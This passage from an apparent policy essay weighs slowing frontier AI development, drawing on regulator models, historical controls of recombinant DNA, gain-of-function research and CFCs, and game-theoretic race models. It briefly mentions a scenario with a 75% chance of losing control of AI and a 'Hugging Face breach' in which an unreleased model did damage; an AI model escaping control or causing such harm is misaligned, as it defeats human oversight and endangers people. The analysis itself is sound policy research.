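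Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, counted only the interests of people now alive and, on Carlsmith's account, found that a delay of at most a few years would benefit them. In Bostrom's model, even a 99% risk of catastrophe does not by itself justify a long delay. The case for delay depends on how fast the risk is falling, which control directly affects. If research would lower the risk by one percentage point a year but there is only an even chance that companies will adopt the results, the expected reduction is half a point. That still outweighs the risk from other threats to civilisation during a year of delay, but, unlike a full point, it does not outweigh the deaths that would occur in that year.

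### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In the paper's scenario, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the scenario has an 18-month period of very rapid progress and a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if nobody slows down. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, so the scenario is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for prediction.

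Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without protection, the final model would exceed the ceiling by a factor of about 57. Researchers would have to halve its hazard almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power. The total is just over 17 months, and the regulator has 30 months. But the regulator has to make both promises before knowing how productive the research will be. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can keep both.

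Gan assumes that the company obeys, which is the same as setting q to 1. The calculation therefore shows what delay could achieve with full control, and a regulator with weaker control would achieve less.

### Can a slowdown use up control?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose slowing it now, because they expect a slowdown to leave society with less control later. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collects and answers many objections of this sort. Several rest on the idea that society can only do a limited amount of slowing and should save it for when it matters most.

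One worry is that the most careful company will lose its lead. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for six months at the most dangerous point and work on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". If the company uses those months too early, a less careful rival may be ahead when the dangerous systems arrive, and the careful company's standards will have little influence. Carlsmith also worries that democracies that slow down could lose ground to authoritarian governments, a risk he thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit.

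This worry applies most to a company or country that slows down alone. A national regulator can hold all the companies in its territory to the same limit. Even a company that drops out can keep publishing safety research for others to use. Grace also doubts that other countries will necessarily keep going, since very different cultures have often ended up with similar caution, as they did over human cloning. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence. Her guess looks better now than it did in 2022 because several such leaders signed the July statement, though signing is much easier than slowing down.

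Another objection is that a pause can create what people call an overhang. If a government stops companies from training larger models but chipmakers keep making chips, unused computing power piles up. When the pause ends, a company can make years of progress in one jump, and nobody will have had time to adapt to the steps in between. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a two-year pause would leave companies with 16 times as much as when it began.

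Gan proposes putting all of the extra computing power into safety research for a year and then resuming development at the original speed. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so development at that speed needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety work. In the scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research is only about 0.7 times as productive as Gan assumes. The danger of an overhang therefore depends on whether someone still controls how companies use the chips. Keeping that control would be difficult here, because companies would go 30 months without serving paying customers, which would give them a strong reason to press for an early end to the arrangement.

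Slowing down early may also use up political support. If a government imposes a costly pause and nothing bad happens, voters may conclude that the warnings were false and refuse the next one. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the ways badly designed restraint could do harm. Grace expects delay to help build support. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread, so even a one-year delay might give people time to change their minds and support a longer one. Neither has much evidence about whether restraint uses up support or builds it. A slowdown can also outlast its justification. Grace mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s.

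The hardest objection is that time may be worth more later, because researchers can learn more about dangerous models once they have similar ones to study. If so, the best plan might be to get as close to the danger as possible and stop there. Grace found this plausible but knew of no decisive analysis and left the question open.

Research done during a later pause may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But it can't reduce dangers that arose earlier, and a late pause can't undo a breach that has already happened. A pause at the start adds little risk, because the first models are not very dangerous to keep running while people wait. In the scenario, progress speeds up so much that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. At full speed, the hazard passes the regulator's ceiling soon after month 13. A regulator that planned to stop development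 at the last moment, but took three months to get a decision through, would miss most of the period it had been saving its effort for.

The case for acting early is stronger still if control may weaken over time. Continuing the invented example, suppose that a late delay is worth 12q because researchers would get more out of it, while an early one is worth 8q. If q, the regulator's chance of stopping a bad technology, is 90% now but only 50% later, the early delay is worth 7.2 and the late one 6. Saving the slowdown for later makes sense only if the regulator will still be able to slow development then.

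### Building the brakes

Carlsmith suggests avoiding some of this dispute by separating slowing down from "building the brakes", which means giving society the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows that it needs to. He thinks the case for the option is especially strong. In the invented example, building brakes raises q, the chance of stopping a bad technology. Raising q from one half to three quarters adds 2 to the value of waiting, and nobody has to know yet whether the technology is bad. Companies can also keep working while governments build the brakes, so the careful leader need not lose its lead and voters don't have to put up with a pause.

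The brakes Carlsmith has in mind for companies within one country are fairly conventional. Before taking a dangerous step, a company would have to give a neutral third party a safety case, which is a detailed argument that the step is safe. Going ahead without approval would be illegal. Governments already ask for something similar from airlines and nuclear power stations, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that they could do it for AI.

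Brakes that work between countries are harder to build. Computing power is the most promising thing to control, because advanced chips depend on a few companies such as ASML and TSMC, and large data centres are difficult to hide. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by reducing research, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

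Restrictions of this kind therefore weaken over time. A fixed training compute threshold, which limits the computation developers may use to train one model, would become twice as permissive every eight months. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, and would need fresh political support each time. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but doubts it could do so for decades.

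How long control is likely to last affects how people should use a delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use a halt to make humans more intelligent, so that the enhanced humans can work out how to make AI safe. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks limits on AI development would probably last. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research, because they can work faster and in greater numbers than people. For that to happen, the rules have to let powerful models keep running throughout the slowdown.

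Somebody also has to be able to decide when development can resume. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks, one before each new level of capability, to a single long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. At each check, inspectors would have to examine the company's methods in detail. This is manageable within one country, but an international inspectorate would probably include people from rival states, and the American government would assume that anything it showed them would soon reach China. The secrets could then help the hidden projects that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Countries could avoid this by agreeing to stop with no plan to restart, but Carlsmith thinks they would be less likely to adopt such an agreement.

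He worries most that restrictions strong enough to stop great powers would themselves be dangerous. Detecting secret research on algorithms worldwide would take surveillance that he finds much scarier than inspecting data centres. A single country that enforced the restrictions through military superiority could also use that superiority for other purposes. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, so that their authority expires unless governments renew it. Sunset clauses would make that authority harder to abuse, but they would also give any government tired of the restrictions a regular chance to let them lapse.

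## When has control of a dangerous technology lasted?

Some restrictions on dangerous technologies have lasted for decades, while others have changed with each new government. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares efforts to manage environmental, health and safety risks over about forty years, mostly in the United States. Parson sorts the cases by whether people understood the danger and whether they could act on it. He finds three kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed fairly well and three that they have found much harder to manage.

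### Risks that have been easier to control

Most of the successes involve harms whose mechanisms were already understood. If a factory using a new process releases mercury, for example, toxicologists already know what mercury does. Control lags behind this knowledge. Regulators often fail in their first attempt or two, because the industry argues that its pollution is too small to matter or that nobody can clean it up at a reasonable price. Both arguments weaken as the industry grows and engineers demonstrate cleaner equipment.

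In nuclear power and civil aviation, precautions built into equipment and routines make up for weak knowledge. Parson argues that the record is far better than people expected in the 1970s. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and he uses an estimate of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson is less satisfied with the controls on nuclear waste and on the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

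Even less is known about a danger that comes from scientific research, since an experiment may disturb a natural process that nobody has disturbed before. Parson's examples are recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research on viruses, and particle colliders, which a few experts feared could destroy the Earth. In each case, specialists disagreed even about whether the danger deserved serious study. But control looked unusually strong, because governments fund much of this research and can attach conditions to the money, and because the researchers belong to small communities that can argue things out among themselves.

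### Risks that have been harder to control

Many of the longest environmental disputes began when scientists discovered that a widely used product did harm in a way nobody had known about. Smog, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals all followed this pattern. At first people know too little about the harm, and by the time they know more, the product is entrenched and hard to control. Parson finds that these problems have gradually come under control, but more slowly than problems whose harms were already familiar.

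Other risks depend on how people react to a technology. When cars become more efficient, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel savings. Genetic enhancement of children is a more worrying example, because parents might feel they had to keep up with one another. Human behaviour is harder to predict than chemistry, and controlling it means monitoring very large numbers of people, which often takes away some of their freedom.

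Both are even weaker for loosely defined technologies, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI, which are hard to write precise rules for. For instance, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

In the easier cases, either knowledge or control was strong enough to make up for weakness in the other, while in the harder ones both were weak. The pattern is useful, but Parson already knew how most of the cases had turned out when he sorted them, and he says that his types overlap and leave some cases out. A strong means of control may also weaken over time, as following a few cases over several decades makes clearer.

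### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, which produces recombinant DNA. Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, because bacteria that escaped might conceivably spread cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off this and certain other experiments. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

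In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

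The scientists could stop because they were doing the experiments themselves, and NIH could enforce its rules because it funded much of the work. Both stayed willing partly because they feared outside intervention. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered several bills but passed none. Hardly anyone had money at stake yet. Genentech, the first prominent company built on the technique, opened only in 1976.

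Scientists used the pause mainly to agree on precautions. Most of the evidence about the risks came later, while they worked under strict rules. Researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* had trouble establishing itself in the human gut, and that viral DNA carried inside bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

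NIH kept control even though most of the restrictions disappeared within a decade. It relaxed them as evidence came in and kept the means of tightening them again. The guidelines and the local safety committees that apply them still exist. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines, after almost fifty years, with a policy covering all research on biological hazards to people. The proposal would reduce paperwork for low-risk work and extend to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money.

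The organisers of Asilomar achieved this partly by keeping the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Their agreement worked among scientists who wanted to avoid an accident, but it could not stop a government from developing weapons.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Virologists do it partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for. The risk is that an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker who then carries it outside. After scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in early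 2013, shortly before new American rules appeared.

In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories renewed concern. On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. It could only ask researchers with other funding to pause their work too. Officials allowed six months for advisers to study the risks and three months to write a policy, so the pause was supposed to last less than a year.

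The U.S. funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause covered 21 projects, but 10 of them eventually received funding through exemptions. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of each proposal by senior health officials, under a framework described in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

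Francis Collins, then NIH's director, did not think the new arrangement changed much. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of the research, called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review would reject the experiments. Reviewers had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks, but nothing explicitly required the benefits to outweigh them. Although the delay had produced a decision procedure, experts still disagreed about whether the research was worth doing.

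Covid led to another round of rules for risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the Biden administration would require special reviews for a wider range of experiments. Universities prepared for the rules to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace them within 120 days. In the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he blamed the previous administration for too little oversight. Two days later, NIH dropped the 2024 rules, according to its *Implementation Update*.

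No replacement policy was ready. In June 2025, NIH said it would end funding for dangerous projects in certain foreign countries and suspend other dangerous projects. The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed in early September without one, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The new policy appeared on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order.

The suspension also raised the question of who decides which research is dangerous. NIH specialists listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the specialists had acted inappropriately. Memoli may have been right about the order's broad wording, but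 the resulting pause did not depend on expert judgment of each experiment.

More than 40 projects stopped. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying that research also does harm.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could do serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Researchers and institutions that break the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya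 (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

Scientists were less sure what the policy prohibited. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 days in another, so the timetable is also unclear. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the new review system exist.

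Parson, writing while the 2014 pause was still in force, counted public funding as a strong means of control. Later history suggests that it is strong but unstable. A president can stop a grant almost overnight, without Congress, and restart it just as easily. Officials rewrote the rules after laboratory accidents, again after a pandemic, and again after a change of government. American rules are stricter now than in 2014, so restraint has not simply weakened over time, but the government lacked a settled way of deciding which experiments to restrain.

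Privately funded research is also still largely outside the restrictions, though Lipsitch argued in 2017 that they should cover it. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal grants to report such work, but according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all of it would take further legislation.

### The ozone layer

Control of ozone-depleting chemicals grew after the chemicals were already in wide use. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, air conditioning and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light.

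Ozone depletion by CFCs was one of Parson's newly discovered mechanisms of harm, and the early response was slow. Producers disputed the theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

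That would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty was easy to strengthen. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science and on possible substitutes. Member countries can then vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without waiting for every government to ratify the change. They brought forward the deadlines in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries had ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

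Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The companies became more willing to accept limits as the evidence improved and they developed substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company with a substitute to sell could gain from a ban, as long as its competitors had to obey it too. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer members pay to phase out CFCs. Companies had years before the final deadlines to redesign refrigerators and other products.

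Control still mattered long after the phase-out. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They could detect the rise only because monitoring stations had stayed open after the problem seemed to be solved. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

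Luckily, the damage was also reversible. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. People began acting on CFCs more than forty years after their introduction. If the ozone layer had collapsed suddenly in 1980, the same treaty would have come too late.

### Control or luck?

Parson warns against reading too much into these successes. After the debates over recombinant DNA and colliders, the research went ahead and nothing terrible happened. The assessments may have been sound, but if the scientists could not tell how large the danger was, their reviews may have been closer to a ritual. Parson says one could still see each case as "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky".

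Fifty years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the true risk is much below 1% a year. If an activity has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The record is even less informative about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record would find none.

Smaller failures are more helpful. Airlines and reactor operators record many faults that hurt nobody, and engineers can use these records to check whether safeguards worked as intended. With recombinant DNA, researchers tested some of the original fears directly. Their experiments could not rule out every danger, but they gave NIH a reason to relax its rules beyond the absence of known disasters, which could have been luck. People disagree about whether virus research has avoided disaster, since scientists still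 dispute whether Covid came from a laboratory or from infected animals.

Three famous cases are also a poor sample. Considering leaded petrol, for example, would make the record look much worse. The cases are more useful for learning how control lasts or fails than for estimating how often each happens.

### Where does AI fit?

AI as a whole clearly fits Parson's label of a loosely defined technology, since the term covers everything from hiring software to systems that write most of their developer's code. Many of AI's dangers also depend on how people react, such as whether companies feel they have to copy a rival that has removed human review. Recursive self-improvement would add a new way for AI to cause harm, and experts disagree about how serious it is.

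Frontier AI is easier to define, and in some ways it resembles nuclear power. A small number of technically competent companies train the models in large data centres, so a regulator knows where to look. But there is no broad agreement that AI needs strict controls, as there is for reactors. Parson also points out that people understand complex systems least well just after a major innovation, and learn more from experience with a stable design. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. Slowing down could give people more experience with each model before the next one arrives.

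Frontier AI also resembles hazardous research, since a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as one did in the Hugging Face breach. But the American government could pause virus research in 2014 because it funded that research. Private companies fund most frontier AI research, so a similar pause would need their agreement or a legal power to stop them. The 2026 policy leaves the same gap for private work on pathogens.

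Like Berg's letter, the July statement came from people doing the research they were worried about. But Berg's colleagues could stop their experiments without losing much, while the AI employees work for companies that might lose billions if they stopped. The comparison with CFCs is also limited. Customers wanted cold food and did not much care which chemical kept it cold, so a substitute could satisfy them. A company that wants the most capable AI model has no obvious substitute, because the capability it wants may be the source of the danger.

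So we understand the risks of frontier AI about as poorly as those of hazardous research. Frontier AI is easier to control than AI in general, because its development is concentrated, but harder to control than nuclear power. For risks this uncertain, Parson would let regulators act earlier, sometimes on the research itself, with rules that they can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would give more of these decisions to technically competent bodies, and he accepts that this would take some power away from elected ones. The Montreal Protocol worked in much this way, with expert panels and limits that governments could adjust. American policy on gain-of-function research was adjustable too, but changes in political leadership caused many of the adjustments. When NIH specialists tried to judge which projects were dangerous, their superiors overruled them.

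## Does competition remove the incentive to slow down?

An AI company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to a rival, which may then build the dangerous system anyway. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into an early formal model of an AI race.

In one model of AI competition, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that this leads to a race to the bottom, because a team that cuts its safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same.

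How far the teams cut safety depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and on the "enmity" between teams, e. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up gives up if s is at most Δ/e.

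The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and half as much enmity, it is 40%. If two teams are tied, they abandon safety altogether.

Extra teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can too, because teams that learn they are nearly level may take more risks. But each team in *Racing to the precipice* moves only once, so no team can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. Information looks more useful in models that allow this response.

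### How far would two rivals go?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard.

Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit, π, rises with its own technology, tᵢ, and falls with its rival's, tⱼ. Development carries a hazard, λ, which depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

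If its rival stands still, a firm keeps going as long as

∂ log π(tᵢ, tⱼ) / ∂tᵢ > λ(tᵢ)

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from developing a little further. If another year of work would raise all future profits by 8% and carries a 5% chance of ending them, the firm continues, but it stops if the chance is 10%. The firm's patience doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

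This rule puts an upper limit on how far the technology can go. Suppose the firms are equally advanced and have reached the point where a further step would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. If one stops there, the other sees this and has no reason to continue. Each firm knows this, so each can stop without fearing that the other will overtake it.

The model also sets a lower bound on how far the leading firm goes, which is the point a monopolist would reach. Fudenberg and Koh use "monopolist" to mean a firm whose rival never advances from its starting position. In the model, a further step is worth at least as much to a firm when its rival is stronger, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist does.

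Consider two firms that share a fixed prize. Firm i's share is

exp(0.2tᵢ) / (exp(0.2tᵢ) + exp(0.2tⱼ))

and the hazard is 0.02t per year, so it starts at zero and reaches 10% a year after five years. This satisfies the paper's conditions. A firm's proportional gain from another year works out at 0.2 times its rival's share.

When the firms are level, the rival's share is one half and the gain is 0.1. The hazard reaches that level after 5 years, which is the upper bound. If the rival stays at its starting level, the gain is 0.2/(exp(0.2t) + 1), which falls to the level of the hazard after about 3.4 years, the lower bound. The cumulative risk of disaster by year t is 1 − exp(−0.01t²), or about 11% at the lower bound and 22% at the upper.

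The firms as a group gain nothing from taking this risk, because the prize is fixed. If they stay level, each receives half of it however far they go, so both would be better off if they both stopped on the first day. But if only one stopped then, the other would continue for 3.4 years and take about two thirds of the prize. Competition here delays the stop without removing the incentive to stop, and the length of the delay depends on how much a lead is worth. If the split of the prize were twice as sensitive to technology (0.4 instead of 0.2), the upper bound would move to 10 years, with a 63% risk of disaster, while the lower bound would hardly change.

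The firms in the model agree on the size of the hazard and care only about their profits, so they give no weight to the deaths of people who own no shares in either firm. Nobody in the model does safety research, so stopping development leaves the technology as dangerous as it was.

The model also assumes that danger comes only from development. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone stops developing it. In that case, firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing, and a severe hazard that has levelled off does not deter them. They face it whether or not they continue, so they may as well continue and collect the profits. A company that thinks the world is already in great danger could reason the same way.

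### Seeing a rival stop

So far, each firm is assumed to notice immediately when the other stops. If noticing takes time, the first firm to stop makes no progress while its rival's technology keeps improving, and the disaster can still happen.

When news is slow enough, both firms racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing course alone. If they do race forever, a disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop. Faster news rules out a permanent race under some further conditions, but each firm would still like the other to stop first. The firms overshoot the original upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

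The news can have to travel very slowly for permanent racing to be an equilibrium. In the paper's main illustration, the hazard from racing is so high that disaster would arrive after one year on average, and permanent racing is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. In a milder case, the hazard is 12% a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 5%, and the discount rate is 10%. The paper's formula then gives a threshold of seven years, and even a poor inspectorate should get the news sooner than that.

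Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that the other cannot tell. In the main illustration, with an average delay of two years, three things can happen:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to certain disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might all stop at once or might all race for ever.
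- Above 17%, two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race for ever. At even odds, the chance is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low, but they come from a case in which racing is nearly suicidal. Firms need more trust in each other to avoid a race when the danger is moderate. In the milder case, with the same two-year delay, they race to disaster unless each puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 53%.

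Better monitoring can also make things worse before it makes them better. It helps a firm that stops first, since its rival finds out sooner. But if the firms have agreed to stop on the same day and can soon check on each other, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other stopped. If both wait, neither stops. In the main illustration, with trust at about 8%, a simultaneous stop is possible if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years to reach the other firm. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the only outcome is disaster. If it takes less than seven months, a firm may be willing to stop first. The problem arises only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, so it is a better argument for making verification fast than for avoiding it.

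### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Carlsmith thinks this description can make the situation look harder than it is. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can catch a hare alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will.

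Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading.

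If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too, since coming first means a lower risk of extinction and a world you prefer. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and you might reasonably decide that leading the world is not worth that risk.

The answer depends on how bad you think it would be if the rival led, and Carlsmith does not put a number on this. Suppose you value a world you lead at 1, a world the rival leads at 0.5 and extinction at 0. The world after a joint slowdown is worth 0.75, and if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected values are then:

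| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, since your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Going slowly is better if you think there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will too. But if you value a world the rival leads at only 0.05, a joint slowdown is worth about 0.47, while rushing alone is still worth 0.5. Rushing is then better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true for any value below one ninth. Governments that regard defeat as almost as bad as extinction therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if they agree completely about the risks.

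Carlsmith points out that in a stag hunt, both sides may defect only because each assumes the other will. Telling the public that a rival will never slow down can therefore make the rival less likely to slow down.

### Pausing and starting again

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* could not restart once they had stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. The world is in danger only while the leading firm is ahead of safety. Pacing in this model means advancing at the same speed as safety.

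Whether firms pace depends on the hazard they would face by racing. Suppose g is one half, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 10% a year, and its rival's lowers it by 6%. For simplicity, let the hazard be constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. The paper's two cutoffs are then

(1 − 0.5) × (10% − 6%) = 2% a year, and (1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year

Below 2%, firms that start level with safety never settle into permanent pacing. Between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. Above 5%, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival kept racing.

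A 1% annual risk of disaster is too low to make these firms slow down, but if they raced for 30 years, the total risk would reach 26%.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster. If g fell to one quarter, the cutoffs would rise to 3% and 7.5%, so firms facing a hazard of 2.5% would lose the option of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, but in practice it depends on whether anyone keeps employing safety researchers and competent officials. Losing the capacity to control risk could therefore also weaken companies' own reasons to hold back.

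Secrecy can also make pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, firms see a rival's system only when it is deployed, so a firm can race in private and build up a lead. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 10%, a hazard of 3% a year can sustain pacing if systems stay hidden for up to 4.8 years. At 2.1%, just above the cutoff, the limit is about five months. However, hidden systems in the extension do no harm until they are deployed. This does not fit the Hugging Face breach, where one of the AI models was an internal prototype.

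### What can one company achieve alone?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the 18-month scenario from the earlier papers to three competing companies. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%. One company slowing alone would therefore achieve 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

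A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Under the common rule, the month has to reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.0025 to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. This is partly because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, but mostly because a month's delay gives the other two companies an advantage in the contest for commercial leadership.

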